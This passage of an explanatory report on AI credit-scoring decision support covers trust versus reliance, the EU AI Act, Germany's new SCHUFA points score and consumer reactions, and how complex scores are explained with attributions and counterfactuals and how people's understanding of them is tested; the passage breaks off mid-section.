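# Trust in explainable AI decision support: understanding, overriding and appealing AI-generated scores

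## What an AI score is and what it means to trust one

An AI score is a number or a band (low, medium, high) that a computer model calculates for a person or a case to inform a decision by a professional or an institution. Banks use scores in deciding who gets a loan. *Essential Services*, a European Commission page of examples for the EU's AI law, describes a credit score as a "numerical representation" of a person's creditworthiness that supports a decision on a loan. Before ruling on bail, some judges see an estimate of how likely a defendant is to reoffend. Some hospital doctors see an estimate of how likely a patient is to deteriorate, and some employers sort job applications by score before anyone reads them. Caseworkers in child protection and benefit offices also use scores.

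People who build or buy AI scoring systems often ask how to make others trust these systems. The question is useful only once they specify whose trust they mean, what that person would be trusting, and what that person would do differently with more trust.

### From a case to a recommendation

A scoring model needs the case in numbers. Take an invented lender. For each applicant it records the missed payments of the past two years, the percentage of income that already goes to debts, and the years in the current job. A computer program goes through the lender's old loans, where the lender knows how things ended, and looks for the weights on those inputs that bring its estimates closest to what the borrowers did. Suppose it arrives at this:

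z = −2 + 0.8 × (missed payments) + 0.03 × (% of income going to debts) − 0.1 × (years in job)

estimated chance of default = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The first line adds up what counts for and against the applicant. The second converts that sum, which could be any number, into a number between 0 and 1. An applicant with one missed payment, debts that take 30% of income and three years in the job gets z = −2 + 0.8 + 0.9 − 0.3 = −0.6, which gives a score of 35%, the chance of default (failing to repay). Many models in use have hundreds of inputs and no formula that anyone could work through by hand, but they produce the same kind of score.

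To turn a score, such as a 35% chance of default, into a recommendation, the lender has to choose a threshold. Suppose the lender earns €500 on a loan that is repaid and loses €2,000 on a default. At a 20% chance of default, the expected gain and loss are equal (0.8 × 500 = 0.2 × 2,000), so the lender sets its threshold there. The loan officer's screen shows "refuse" above 20% and "approve" below it, so the applicant at 35% gets "refuse". A public lender with a duty to serve poorer borrowers could use the same model, set the threshold at 40%, and approve the same applicant. A dispute about a refusal may therefore be about the threshold, in which case explaining the model will not settle it.

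### What 84% accuracy means to a refused applicant

The invented lender has 1,000 applicants. If it lent to all of them, 800 would repay and 200 would default. The score divides them like this:

| | Would repay | Would default | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score recommends approval | 700 | 60 | 760 |
| Score recommends refusal | 100 | 140 | 240 |
| Total | 800 | 200 | 1,000 |

A recommendation is right here if it approves someone who would repay or refuses someone who would default. That makes 700 + 140 = 840 of the 1,000 recommendations right, so the lender can truthfully advertise the score as 84% accurate.

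The 84% is an average over all applicants, most of whom were approved. The score is right for 92% of the 760 approved applicants, but for only 140 of the 240 refused, or 58%. The other 100 people refused, or 42%, would have paid the money back. A refused applicant who reads the 84% figure will probably mistake it for the chance that their own refusal was right.

Even the 58% figure doesn't apply to this particular applicant, because it covers both people who are almost sure to default and people who are barely over the threshold. If the applicant's score of 35% is well calibrated, about 35 in 100 people with that score will default and 65 will repay. The lender still refuses them all, because the 35 defaults would cost it €70,000 and the 65 repaid loans would bring in only €32,500. So a refusal can make sense for the lender even when the applicant would probably have repaid.

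Accuracy can also make a model look less useful than it is. If the invented lender approved everyone without a model, it would be right in 80% of cases, so the model's gain of four percentage points looks small. But approving everyone would earn the lender nothing (800 × €500 less 200 × €2,000), while following the score earns it €230,000. Accuracy gives a default and a lost customer equal weight, although the two mistakes have different consequences for both the lender and the customer.

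A real lender doesn't have the full table either. It sees the 60 defaults among the people it approved, but it never learns whether the 240 others would have repaid, and they can't prove that they would have.

### Whose trust is at issue

The decision-maker is the professional who sees the score and decides, in this case the loan officer. A general opinion of the model is of limited use to her because she needs to recognize when it is wrong about a particular applicant. To do that, she has to know what information the model used, how well it performs on similar applicants, and which relevant facts were unavailable to it, such as that the missed payment was the bank's own mistake.

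The affected person is the person the decision is about, who usually never uses the system. Vereschak, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024), in *Trust in AI-assisted Decision Making*, point out that users and affected people can want different things from the same explanation. A user may want to know how much a recommendation will help save money, while the affected person may want to know whether it is biased against their group. A refused applicant also wants to know whether the information was correct, what counted against them, and whether they can do anything about it.

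An outside checker, such as an auditor, a regulator or a court, has to judge the whole arrangement without taking part in it. The checker can learn little from a single case, and so needs error rates over many cases and for different groups, as well as figures on how often the officers followed the score. When a decision is disputed, the checker also needs records good enough to reconstruct it.

Trust in an AI score seems to depend on people and institutions as well as on the software. Vereschak and colleagues interviewed seven people who develop AI systems and seven people affected by decisions made with such systems, across finance, law, management and medicine. They found that trust depended more on the other people involved than on the system's features. Fourteen interviewees, some of them recruited through colleagues and friends, are weak evidence on their own, but Biały, Elliot and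 Meckin (2025) reached a similar conclusion from 251 studies of public attitudes in *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors*. They found that trust depends on the institution's history and on the sector, and that a patient's trust in a diagnostic tool may come partly from trust in the health system behind it. Similarly, an applicant whom the invented lender treated badly ten years ago may still distrust it even if it has bought a better model.

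### Trust, reliance and the difference between them

The main definition of trust in automation comes from Lee and See. As Vereschak and colleagues give it, trust is an attitude, the expectation that an agent will achieve one's goal "in a situation characterized by uncertainty and vulnerability". The loan officer trusts the score if she expects it to help her lend well, although she can't verify it and will have to answer for the bad loans. By this definition, somebody who plays with a demonstration version isn't trusting the score, because they have nothing to lose, and neither is somebody who follows the score while expecting it to fail. The interviewees added that the task has to be complex, presumably because nobody needs trust for what they can check at a glance.

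Reliance means following the system's advice, as when the officer sees "refuse" and refuses. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), a review of 22 experiments on people who decide with AI advice, separates trust, a broad impression of a system, from reliance, which shows case by case. Either can occur without much of the other. An officer may think little of the score and follow it anyway because her employer leaves her no choice. She may also think highly of it for a bad reason, such as its tendency to agree with her.

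Overreliance means following wrong advice, as when the officer turns away one of the 100 applicants who would have repaid because the screen showed "refuse". Raees and Papangelis trace it to a belief that the system is superior, which researchers call automation bias when it becomes a habit. Underreliance means rejecting right advice, as when she lends to one of the 140 against the recommendation and he defaults. It can come from confidence in one's own judgement or from a dislike of advice from a machine (algorithm aversion). Appropriate reliance means following advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. For example, the officer accepts the refusal of a hopelessly indebted applicant, but overrides the next refusal and lends because she notices that the missed payment was the bank's error.

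This is why high trust is not a goal in itself. Suppose a training course led every officer at the invented lender to trust the score completely. They would follow all 1,000 recommendations, which would eliminate underreliance, but they would repeat all 160 of the score's mistakes and be right in 84% of cases. General distrust is no better. An officer who overrode 50 recommendations at random would, on average, correct 8 mistakes and make 42 new ones. Officers would make better decisions if they could tell the 160 wrong recommendations from the 840 correct ones.

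A questionnaire about trust does not measure that ability, and Raees and Papangelis conclude from the recent evidence that trust measurements do not show whether people rely on AI appropriately. Novices played the decision-maker in 20 of their 22 experiments, so any particular result may not apply to loan officers or judges. The argument doesn't depend on who took part, because trust concerns the system as a whole. An officer whose trust in a score exactly matches its 84% record still doesn't know which of today's recommendations are bad.

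Too much trust can harm applicants in a different way. Vereschak and colleagues cite earlier work by Ramesh and colleagues in which people overtrusted AI in financial decisions because they saw it as a higher authority. That kind of trust suits lenders, but it can keep a borrower with a good case from thinking to object.

### Override, appeal and perceived justice

A decision-maker overrides a score when they depart from what it recommends. An officer does this by lending to the applicant with the bank's error on file although the screen shows "refuse". The loan to one of the 140 was also an override. Overrides are not inherently good or bad, but the officer's decision to lend to the applicant with the error on file corrects a mistake if that applicant repays.

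In an appeal, the affected person asks for a review of a decision already made. If the officer had missed the error and refused the application, the applicant could send the lender the bank's letter of apology and ask it to look again.

A decision is contestable if the affected person can challenge it and have it changed. If a reviewer at the hypothetical lender can read the letter, correct the record and grant the loan, the refusal is contestable. An appeal form alone does not make it so. If the reviewer is authorized only to confirm that the model ran without a fault, the refusal will stand however often the applicant appeals.

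Whether people feel fairly treated is a separate question, which researchers divide according to what people are judging. Distributive justice concerns the outcome. A refused applicant may find it unfair that a colleague with the same income and debts got a loan. Procedural justice concerns the process, and she may object that nobody at the lender looked at her file before refusing her. Informational justice concerns the explanation she received, such as a letter that gives "insufficient score" as the only reason. These perceptions can differ from the facts. An applicant may accept one of the 100 mistaken refusals as fair because the letter was courteous and detailed, or feel insulted by a sound refusal because the letter was curt. A lender that measures only perceived fairness could therefore improve its results by writing better letters, without correcting any mistaken refusals.

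### High-risk systems under the EU AI Act

Many such scores are also regulated in the European Union under the AI Act, its general law on artificial intelligence. The Act bans some practices and puts heavy duties on "high-risk" systems, which the European Commission's *AI Act* page describes as uses that can pose serious risks to health, safety or fundamental rights. According to the Commission's *Article 6*, a system is high-risk if it is a product, or a safety component of one, that must pass a third-party assessment under EU product law, or if its use is listed in Annex III of the Act. *AI Act Documents*, a copy of the text, shows that the list covers systems that evaluate people's creditworthiness or establish their credit score, except those for detecting financial fraud. A provider may argue that a listed system is exempt because it does not materially influence decisions, but not if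 the system profiles people, as a credit score does. The invented lender's score is therefore high-risk even though a loan officer makes the final decision. The duties do not apply yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amending regulation, sets the starting date at 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, and the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* confirms both dates. Systems already in use by then come under the Act only if their design changes significantly, so a private lender that installs its score in November 2027 and leaves the design alone may never owe these duties. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

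## Building a score that people can work out for themselves

An organisation can produce a score with a points table, which anyone who knows the facts of a case can add up, or with a model too complex to work through by hand, accompanied by an explanation of what the model did. The points table may be somewhat less accurate, though researchers disagree about how much. Germany's main credit bureau switched to a points table in March 2026, and some people who complained rejected their scores even though they could see the whole calculation.

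### How a points table works

A points scorecard gives a fixed number of points for each fact about a person, and the score is the sum. The invented lender can turn its formula into a scorecard by multiplying everything by −10, so that more points mean less risk:

points = 20 − 8 × (missed payments) − 0.3 × (% of income going to debts) + 1 × (years in job)

The applicant with one missed payment, debts that take 30% of income and three years in the job gets 20 − 8 − 9 + 3 = 6 points. The lender's threshold, a 20% chance of default, works out at just under 14 points. So the applicant can see that the missed payment decided the outcome, because without it she would have 14 points and get the loan. If the missed payment was the bank's mistake, she knows it is worth disputing.

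So far, the points contain the same information as the formula. Most scorecards simplify further by sorting people into bands. The lender might deduct 9 points for anyone whose debts take between 20% and 40% of income. An applicant at 21% and one at 39% would then get the same deduction, although the formula puts them 5.4 points apart. The points for each line of a scorecard also don't depend on the other lines. If a missed payment is a much worse sign in somebody with heavy debts, a complex model can learn that from the old loans, but a points table will miss it unless its designer adds a line for the combination.

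### The cost in accuracy

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin made the best-known case for simple models in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead* (2019). A black box is a model whose workings people can't follow, because it is too complicated or because its owner keeps it secret. Rudin argues that an explanation of a black box is a second, simpler model that imitates the first. If the imitation were perfect, the lender could use it instead of the black box. Otherwise, it is wrong about some applicants, and a refused applicant can't tell whether she is one of them.

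Rudin also thinks that a black-box model is often no more accurate than a simple one. When the data come as meaningful columns, such as missed payments and debts, many models tend to predict about equally well, and there is a good chance that one of them is simple. Her main example is from Broward County, Florida, where a short list of rules about age, sex and previous offences predicted rearrest about as well as COMPAS, a commercial tool that can draw on more than 130 items.

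In *It's Just Not That Simple*, Bell, Solano-Kamaiko and colleagues (2022) tested the supposed trade-off on two public-policy problems. They measured accuracy, and they measured understanding by asking people to predict a model's output, identify its most important input, and rate their own understanding of it. They found no direct trade-off, which supports Rudin's view. But people could understand black boxes as well as the supposedly interpretable models, and more information about a model sometimes confused them.

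In a larger test of accuracy, *Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-off* (Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues, 2025) compared seven interpretable models with seven common machine-learning models on 20 data sets and found no strict trade-off between performance and interpretability for data in tables. Like a points table, these interpretable models add up a result for each input. But they use a curve for each input, which can follow the data more closely than four or five bands can, so scorecards would probably be less accurate than this finding suggests.

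Credit data also give some reason to doubt that simple scores predict as well as complex ones. *Benchmarking State-of-the-Art Classification Algorithms for Credit Scoring* (Lessmann, Baesens and colleagues, 2015) compared 41 methods on eight credit data sets. Several of the more complex methods predicted defaults better than logistic regression, which is the standard method for building scorecards and the one used for the invented lender's formula.

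Even a small loss of accuracy costs money. Suppose the invented lender's points table let through 65 defaulters instead of 60, and refused 105 people who would have repaid instead of 100. Accuracy would fall from 84% to 83%, and profit from €230,000 to €217,500. But the lender would earn €500 from each applicant who spotted an error in her own points, got the loan and repaid it, so 25 such corrections per 1,000 applicants would make up the difference. A benchmark can't show whether a lender would get 25, because that depends on how bad the lender's own data are.

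### Germany's new credit score

SCHUFA is a private credit bureau owned mainly by German banks. According to Jäger's (2026) consumer guide, *Neuerungen bei der Schufa*, the bureau holds data on about 68 million people, and some 11,000 companies can query it. A low score can keep someone from getting a loan, a flat or a phone contract.

Outsiders used to know only some of the factors in SCHUFA's score. Verbraucherzentrale Hamburg, a consumer advice organisation, lists the number of current accounts, credit cards and phone contracts among them, and describes a simulator on SCHUFA's website that used a few of the criteria. Consumers could obtain a "basic score", but companies received one of six industry-specific scores instead.

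SCHUFA launched the replacement score on 17 March 2026. According to Huertas, in *The 2026 SCHUFA score reforms and implications for financial services firms*, it uses twelve criteria instead of about 250 pieces of data. Huertas says the change came after EU court rulings on credit scoring had made more openness hard to avoid. SCHUFA says the score runs from 100 to 999 points and that consumers and companies see the same number. It calls this the world's first completely transparent score for credit checks.

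SCHUFA maintains that the new score still predicts well after the cut from 250 to twelve, and that tests by its corporate customers confirmed this. Huertas repeats the claim without the figures needed to judge how much accuracy was lost, and advises lenders to check whether the score is still good enough for their purposes.

### Adding up one person's points

SCHUFA has published how many points each answer earns. Here is an invented applicant who has always paid her bills and who moved house eight months ago:

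| Criterion | Possible points | Her situation | Her points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment defaults | 100–264 | None | 264 |
| Age of oldest bank contract | 0–69 | 10 years | 49 |
| Age of oldest credit card | 0–81 | 5 years | 59 |
| Time at current address | 0–94 | 8 months | 6 |
| Age of newest credit line | 0–36 | No credit line | 36 |
| Inquiries and new contracts for current accounts and credit cards, past 12 months | 0–117 | One | 82 |
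| Inquiries from outside banking, past 12 months | 0–99 | Two | 71 |
| New instalment loans, past 12 months | 0–66 | None | 66 |
| Longest remaining term of an instalment loan | 0–61 | No current loan | 61 |
| Credit status | 0–19 | Earlier instalment loan repaid | 19 |
| Property loan or guarantee for one | 0–55 | None | 0 |
| Identity check | 0–38 | Done | 38 |
| Total | 100–999 | | 751 |

More than a third of her points come from having no payment default. A default is usually an undisputed bill left unpaid after at least two written reminders. While a default is open, SCHUFA calculates no score and only tells companies that the default exists. If she had a default and paid it, she would get 100 points on that line instead of 264, lowering her total to 587. If nothing else changed, her total would rise to 622 after one year and 639 after two, then return to 751 after three, when the entry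 would stop counting. She would therefore regain 112 of the 164 lost points only after three years, although SCHUFA describes the influence of a settled default as decreasing over time.

The table also lets outsiders check SCHUFA's statements. SCHUFA says it halved the weight of inquiries, from 40% in its current score for banks to around 20%. The two lines for inquiries offer 117 and 99 points, together 21.6% of the 999 total, which is consistent with the 20% figure. Outsiders cannot check the 40% figure this way.

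Some steps are so odd that few people would guess them. SCHUFA gives 24 points to someone with no credit card, because there is no credit risk, but none to someone whose first card is less than six months old. The new cardholder gets 14 points after six months and 23 after a year, which is still less than she had without a card. If the bank's inquiry was her first in twelve months, she loses another 35 points. A first credit card can therefore lower the score of somebody who has done nothing wrong by 59 points, although in the long run a cardholder can get up to 81 points for having one.

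### Why people with unchanged finances felt downgraded

*Der neue SCHUFA-Score* (2026), a report by the federation of German consumer organisations (vzbv), contains some of the earliest evidence of how people reacted to the new score. The federation looked for common themes in detailed descriptions of especially striking cases from local advice centres between March and May 2026. People who are content with their score have little reason to visit an advice centre, and the report covers only a selection of cases from those who do. As vzbv acknowledges, the cases can't show how common such problems are.

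According to SCHUFA's own figures, which Huertas reports, 83% of consumers stayed in the same class as before (the classes have names such as "excellent" and "good"), 9% moved to a better one and 8% to a worse one, most often from "excellent" to "good". If those percentages apply to all 68 million people on file, about 5.4 million moved to a worse class. The reform could therefore have angered many people even though most stayed in the same class.

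Several people in vzbv's cases fell to a lower class although they had changed nothing about their finances. One complained that the new system dropped him sharply a day after the old one had moved him up. SCHUFA had replaced the criteria, the weights and the scale at the same time, so a person's class could fall even if nothing in their life had changed.

The points table doesn't help much here, because it explains the new score but not why it differs from the old one. To find out why her score fell from "excellent" to "acceptable", a consumer would also need the old calculation, which SCHUFA never published in the same form. This may be why people told the advice centres that they couldn't see which factors had caused the change, even though all the new factors were public. Those who asked SCHUFA said they received general descriptions of the procedure or no answer.

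Another man had more than €300,000 in cash, no debts and a score of 695, which he felt harmed him. He thought the score was plainly wrong because he could pay almost any bill. But the score estimates how people with similar records have behaved, and none of its twelve criteria covers income or savings. Having no debts even counts against him on one criterion, because SCHUFA gives 55 points for a property loan and none for not having one. It reasons that people with such loans default less often, since banks check them thoroughly and usually lend only to people in a stable position.

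Other complaints concerned behaviour most people would call sensible, such as moving to a cheaper bank. Someone whose only bank contract is a ten-year-old current account has 49 points for its age. If they change banks and the old contract no longer counts, they lose those 49 points and another 35 for the inquiry. A 22-year-old objected to having the normal circumstances of his age counted as risks. Age itself isn't a criterion in SCHUFA's table, although Huertas lists it as one. But 244 of the 999 points depend on how long someone has had a bank contract, a credit card and an address, and a 22-year-old is too young to have had a credit card for 15 years.

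People also complained about plain errors. One man told his advice centre that SCHUFA would correct its record of how long he had lived at his address only if he paid for a registration certificate and sent it in. With the table, he could at least work out how much a wrong date might lower his score. Eight months at an address earns 6 points and ten years earns 63, a difference of 57 points.

SCHUFA defends the weights on statistical grounds. It says that people who have lived somewhere only briefly run a higher risk of payment difficulties, and that long contracts count in people's favour because they have proved over a longer period that they can meet their obligations. It advises people to choose financial products they can keep, and to make any comparisons within 28 days, since it counts several inquiries in that time as one. Jäger reports SCHUFA's answer about young people, which is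 that two thirds of those aged 18 to 25 are in the classes "good" or "excellent". According to vzbv, SCHUFA says it is working on the problem of people who switch contracts.

### How many companies use it

Consumers and companies see the same number only where the company has switched to the new score. SCHUFA says around 25% of the companies that used its industry scores have switched, including eight of its 100 largest score customers. It expects about 50% of all customers, and 25 of the top 100, to have switched by the end of 2026. Banks generally have to notify their supervisor and get approval before they switch, so SCHUFA has allowed a transition until the end of 2028.

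Lenders are switching more slowly than early reports suggested. Before the launch, about two thirds of SCHUFA's largest customers had agreed to switch, according to a Handelsblatt article that BIIA reposted. For now, someone can add up her 751 points correctly and then apply to a lender that still uses one of the old scores. Even a lender that has switched sets its own threshold and may also look at her income and spending, so she can't tell from the table whether her score will get her the loan.

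### Being able to compute a score and accepting its weights

"What does my flat have to do with my finances?" one consumer asked in Hesse. He understood from the table that his address counted, but he did not accept that it should.

Under the table's scoring, someone who has lived at one address for 20 years, with no payment defaults or inquiries, loses 167 points if she moves house and then applies for two bank accounts more than 28 days apart. She loses 94 for the address and 73 for the inquiries. Someone who ignored reminders until a bill became a default, and has only just paid it, loses 164. Many people would call the second person the greater risk, and the table gives no evidence that they are wrong.

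Someone might object that the weights are inaccurate. SCHUFA could respond by publishing how often people default after one year at an address and after twenty, when the other eleven criteria are the same. Its page on the criterion cites "the statistics" but gives no default rates, so people can use the published weights to check that their score was added up correctly, but not whether the weights are justified.

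The consumer in Hesse may instead have meant that his address shouldn't count even if it predicts defaults. Suppose the invented lender found that 24% of applicants who had recently moved defaulted, against 19% of the others. A weight for moving would be statistically sound, but 76 out of 100 movers would still repay. Someone who had moved for a better job could accept these figures and still think it unfair to lose points for moving, so more accurate statistics wouldn't persuade her.

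Published weights also change how people behave. vzbv reports that some consumers now feel forced to consider their score when choosing contracts. SCHUFA wants people to be able to influence their score, and paying bills on time is a good habit to encourage. But if people keep an old credit card only for the points, the card's age will become a weaker sign of how they handle money, and the score will gradually become less predictive.

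SCHUFA would have avoided many of these arguments with a complex model, since people can't object to a weight they don't know about, but that seems to me a poor reason to prefer one. Some of the choices are also no longer SCHUFA's alone. A new section of Germany's data protection law will govern credit scoring from November 2026. It specifies which categories of data a score may use, according to the Bundesregierung's *Auskunfteien und ihre Folgen für Verbraucherinnen und Verbraucher* (2026), the government's answer to questions from members of parliament. The government is also funding a study, due to run until the end of 2026, of what a fair and open credit score would require.

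## Explaining a complex score and testing whether people understand it

A lender that uses a complex model has no points table to publish, so it needs extra software to explain individual scores. As Rudin warned, these explanations can be wrong about what the model did. Even an accurate explanation can fail to help the reader understand the score.

An explanation is faithful if it matches how the model arrived at the score. Sun's (2026) doctoral thesis, *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, distinguishes faithfulness from plausibility (whether the explanation seems coherent and understandable) and utility (whether it helps people do what they are trying to do). A loan officer can judge whether an explanation is plausible by reading it, but not whether it is faithful. If her screen says a missed payment lowered the score, the explanation sounds reasonable whether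 or not the model used the missed payment.

Suppose the invented lender has replaced its formula with a complex model that scores applicants on a new scale, where a higher score means lower risk. The average score is 600 and the cutoff for approval is 550. An applicant with one missed payment, a short account history and a fairly good income gets 510, and the lender refuses her.

### Dividing the score among the inputs

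A feature attribution is an explanation that says how much each input raised or lowered the score. The invented applicant's looks like this:

| | Points |
|---|---|
| Average score | 600 |
| Missed payment | −80 |
| Short account history | −25 |
| Income | +15 |
| Her score | 510 |

Software has to work out how much each input contributed to a score by running the model many times, because the model doesn't contain a list of these contributions. It often uses a method that the mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised in 1953 for dividing a team's winnings among its members. In this method, the members join one at a time, and each member's share is the amount they add when they join, averaged over every possible joining order. SHAP, a popular program based on this idea, treats the inputs as the members and the difference between the applicant's score and the average score as the winnings.

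The program starts with an estimate of 600, which uses none of the applicant's details, and then enters her details one by one. For the details it hasn't entered yet, it uses values from other applicants, runs the model on the combinations and averages the results to get a new estimate. If it enters her short account history first, the estimate falls from 600 to 565, a loss of 35. If it enters her income first, the estimate rises to 605, and the short history then lowers it to 590, a loss of only 15. The loss is smaller because this model deducts fewer points for a short history when the applicant earns well. History comes before income in half of the possible orders and after it in the other half, so the program reports the average of −35 and −15, which is −25. Income adds 5 points if it comes before history and 25 if it comes after, so its figure is +15. The missed payment lowers the estimate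 by 80 points in every order.

For any number of inputs n, the Shapley value of input i is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]

where the sum runs over every set S of inputs that leaves out i. The term v(S) is the average score when the inputs in S have the applicant's own values and the rest come from other people. The fraction with the factorials is the share of orders in which exactly the inputs in S come before i. The values always add up to the gap between the applicant's score and the average, here −90. Three inputs can arrive in 6 orders, but ten can arrive in more than 3.6 million, so programs often use a sample of the orders or a mathematical shortcut.

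The list shows the applicant that the missed payment accounts for most of the points she lost. She may wrongly conclude that an ordinary account history would give her back 25 points. With other applicants' histories in place of her own, her score would rise by only 15 points on average, to 525, because her income already reduces the effect of her history. She may also underestimate the effect of the missed payment. Without it, her score would rise by 90 points, not 80, because a clean record earns 10 points relative to the average, which includes applicants with missed payments. If one applicant in nine has a missed payment, eight people at +10 balance one at −80.

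An attribution can also be unfaithful. When the program borrows values from other people, it creates applicants who couldn't exist, such as a 20-year-old with a 30-year-old bank account. The model's scores for them are close to meaningless, but they still go into the average. Some versions borrow only realistic values, but these can give points to an input the model never uses if it is correlated with one the model does use.

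Other programs delete or replace one input at a time and measure how the score changes, or fit a simple formula to the model's results for slightly altered copies of the applicant's data. Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* that such methods can disagree, and that the people who receive the explanation can't check which is right.

The developers can also partly check whether the inputs an explanation ranks highest are the ones that most affect the score. In *How model accuracy and explanation fidelity influence user trust in AI*, Papenmeier, Englebienne and Seifert (2019) used programs that sorted tweets into offensive and inoffensive ones. They had software pick the four words that counted most in each tweet, then gave the sorting program only those words. Their most accurate program reached the same verdict as on the full tweet 98% of the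 time, compared with 74% when the four words were picked at random. The invented lender could run a similar check by testing whether changing the top-ranked inputs moves the score more than changing the bottom-ranked ones. The result would depend on the new values it chose, and Baer and colleagues note that different checks can rate the same explanation differently.

### Searching for a change that would bring approval

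A counterfactual explanation describes a change in the inputs that would have changed the outcome. For the invented applicant, it could read, "If you had not missed a payment, you would have scored 600 and we would have approved the loan."

To find it, a program looks for an altered version of the application that scores at least 550 and differs as little as possible from the real one. The developer has to define how to measure that difference, for instance by deciding whether one fewer missed payment is a bigger change than €500 more income a month. The developer also locks inputs that nobody can change, such as age, and rules out impossible values. With other settings, the program's result for the same applicant might be that she needs an account two years older and €600 more income a month. Some programs are designed to return several alternatives that differ from each other.

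A counterfactual is easier to check than an attribution, because the lender can run the model on the altered application and see whether it passes. Röber, Goedhart and colleagues (2026) warn in *Improving Understanding and Trust in AI* that some methods don't guarantee that the suggested change would have the promised effect, so the check is worth making every time.

Even when the sentence about the missed payment is true, it doesn't tell the applicant that her account history also counted against her. She can't undo a missed payment, so the sentence is of little practical use to her unless the missed payment was the bank's mistake. It also applies only to the lender's current system, which may have a new model or a higher cutoff by the time she has a clean record.

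A point counterfactual gives a single value, such as €600 more a month, while an interval counterfactual gives a range, such as €600 to €900 more a month with an account two to four years older. Röber and colleagues used a method that searches for a region of altered cases with the desired result, rather than a single case that may only just achieve it. A range should show people more of how the model behaves and give applicants more ways to reach the target.

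### Similar cases and written reasons

The lender could instead show the applicant three earlier applicants who resembled her, with scores of 495, 520 and 535, all refused. Cau and Spano (2025) used this kind of explanation in a loan experiment, reported in *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions*. They put all the inputs on a common scale, measured the distance from the current application to each one in the training data, and showed the three nearest with the model's predictions for them. They highlighted the details that differed from the current application.

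The applicant can see that the lender treated her like others in her position, but not why, because she has many things in common with the three similar applicants and any of those things could be the reason. The distance measure used to choose them is also separate from the model. It may count a difference in loan size as heavily as a missed payment, although the model gives the payment far more weight, and so pick applicants who look similar but got their scores for different reasons. The cases also don't show whether those refusals were right.

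A language model can turn any of this into a letter. The lender gives it the score, the cutoff and the list of attributions, and asks for a polite explanation. It might write: "The main reason was a missed payment. Your account is also fairly new, which suggests that you have little experience of managing money." The missed payment and the new account come from the list, but the language model added the remark about managing money, which corresponds to nothing in the scoring model. The letter also omits that the applicant's income helped her. She will probably find it clearer than the table, although it is less accurate.

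The problem is worse if the language model itself assesses the application and then gives its reasons. Its explanation is also generated text and may not reflect the calculation that led to the verdict, and the same is true of the step-by-step reasoning that many such models write before they answer. As Sun notes, an explanation can be readable and persuasive without matching the process behind the decision. A lender could test a stated reason by removing the missed payment from the application and running the model again. If the verdict stays the same and the new letter gives a different reason, the lender has grounds to doubt both letters.

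Written reasoning seems to persuade people whether it is brief or extensive. In *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge*, Chen, Gao and Liang (2025) ran a preregistered experiment with 752 people who sometimes knew things that the AI did not. Seeing the AI's reasoning at either length made them trust the AI more, agree with it more and make less use of what they alone knew. Similarly, a fluent paragraph about the missed payment could make the loan officer less likely to act on her knowledge that it was the bank's mistake.

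### How to test comprehension

Comprehension means being able to answer questions about the score correctly. The invented lender could test its officers with three tasks.

The officers could study 20 past applicants with their scores and explanations, then predict whether the model would approve new applicants. If the explanations are attributions, the lender has to hide them for the new applicants along with the scores, because an officer could add up the attributions to get the score. The test also needs equal numbers of approvals and refusals. The lender approves 76% of applicants, so an officer who understood nothing could otherwise get 76% right by always answering "approve".

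They could also say which change would alter the outcome. One question is whether the applicant with 510 points would get the loan if she had a typical account history. She would not, since she would have about 525 points. An officer who wrongly adds back the full 25 points gets 535 and also answers no, so the question doesn't reveal the mistake. If the question assumes a cutoff of 530, the same officer would wrongly answer yes, and the test can detect the error.

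The hardest task, and the one closest to an officer's job, is to spot a case where the model is wrong. The lender can plant known errors among sound cases, such as an income typed with an extra zero. An attribution can help the officer catch that error, because an unusually large plus for income should make the officer look at the figure. It doesn't help with a missed payment that the bank recorded by mistake, because the false record lowers the score by 80 points, as a real one would. The officer has to find that error in the applicant's papers. Most of the cases should be sound, because otherwise an officer could pass by objecting to everything.

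Many organisations would find it cheaper to ask people to rate the statement "I understand how the AI works" from 1 to 5 than to test their understanding. Baer and colleagues compared such ratings with how well people did on a test. They showed 200 adults with university degrees a series of jagged curves that an AI had supposedly sorted into two classes. The class depended on whether one short stretch of the curve contained a peak or a valley, and a coloured band marked that stretch. Because the researchers had invented both the curves and the rule, they knew what a correct explanation was and could shift the band so that it was only partly right. Each person practised on 20 curves with feedback and then predicted the class of 20 more without it, where guessing would give 50% accuracy.

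| Overlap of the band with the right stretch | Average share predicted correctly | People who could describe the rule |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 69% | 14 of 51 |
| 85% | 63% | 17 of 51 |
| 70% | 54% | 4 of 50 |
| 55% | 53% | 2 of 48 |

The drop between 100% and 70% overlap is clear, but the difference between 100% and 85% could be chance. The averages don't show how much people differed. With a perfect explanation, 23 of the 51 got at least 16 predictions right, while many of the others were close to guessing. Nine of those 23 described a wrong rule and two described none. These 11 may have learned to use the band without understanding the rule, or may have been unable to put it into words. A lender that tests officers only on prediction could therefore pass some who would give applicants the wrong reason.

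People's ratings of their own understanding were a poor guide to whether they could predict the AI. In the groups with 70% and 55% overlap, 40% and 37% of people agreed that they understood how the AI worked, although hardly anyone in those groups could predict it. With a fully correct explanation, 59% agreed. Ratings correlated somewhat with performance when the explanation was fully correct (0.28 to 0.43), but mostly didn't otherwise. They are therefore least useful to a lender that doesn't know how faithful its explanations are, as is usually the case.

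Baer and colleagues chose a task that nobody had prior knowledge of. Loan officers do have prior knowledge, which could help them notice a bad explanation or lead them to read their own ideas into it.

### Ranges, single changes and no explanation

Researchers think well of counterfactual explanations, partly because people often ask why one thing happened and not another. But Röber and colleagues cite a count showing that only 7% of papers that propose a method for generating counterfactuals include any evaluation with users.

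In their own experiment, 236 participants estimated Dutch house prices with an AI's help. Each person got either attributions, point counterfactuals, interval counterfactuals or no explanation throughout. The counterfactuals described what would have made a house worth €50,000 less.

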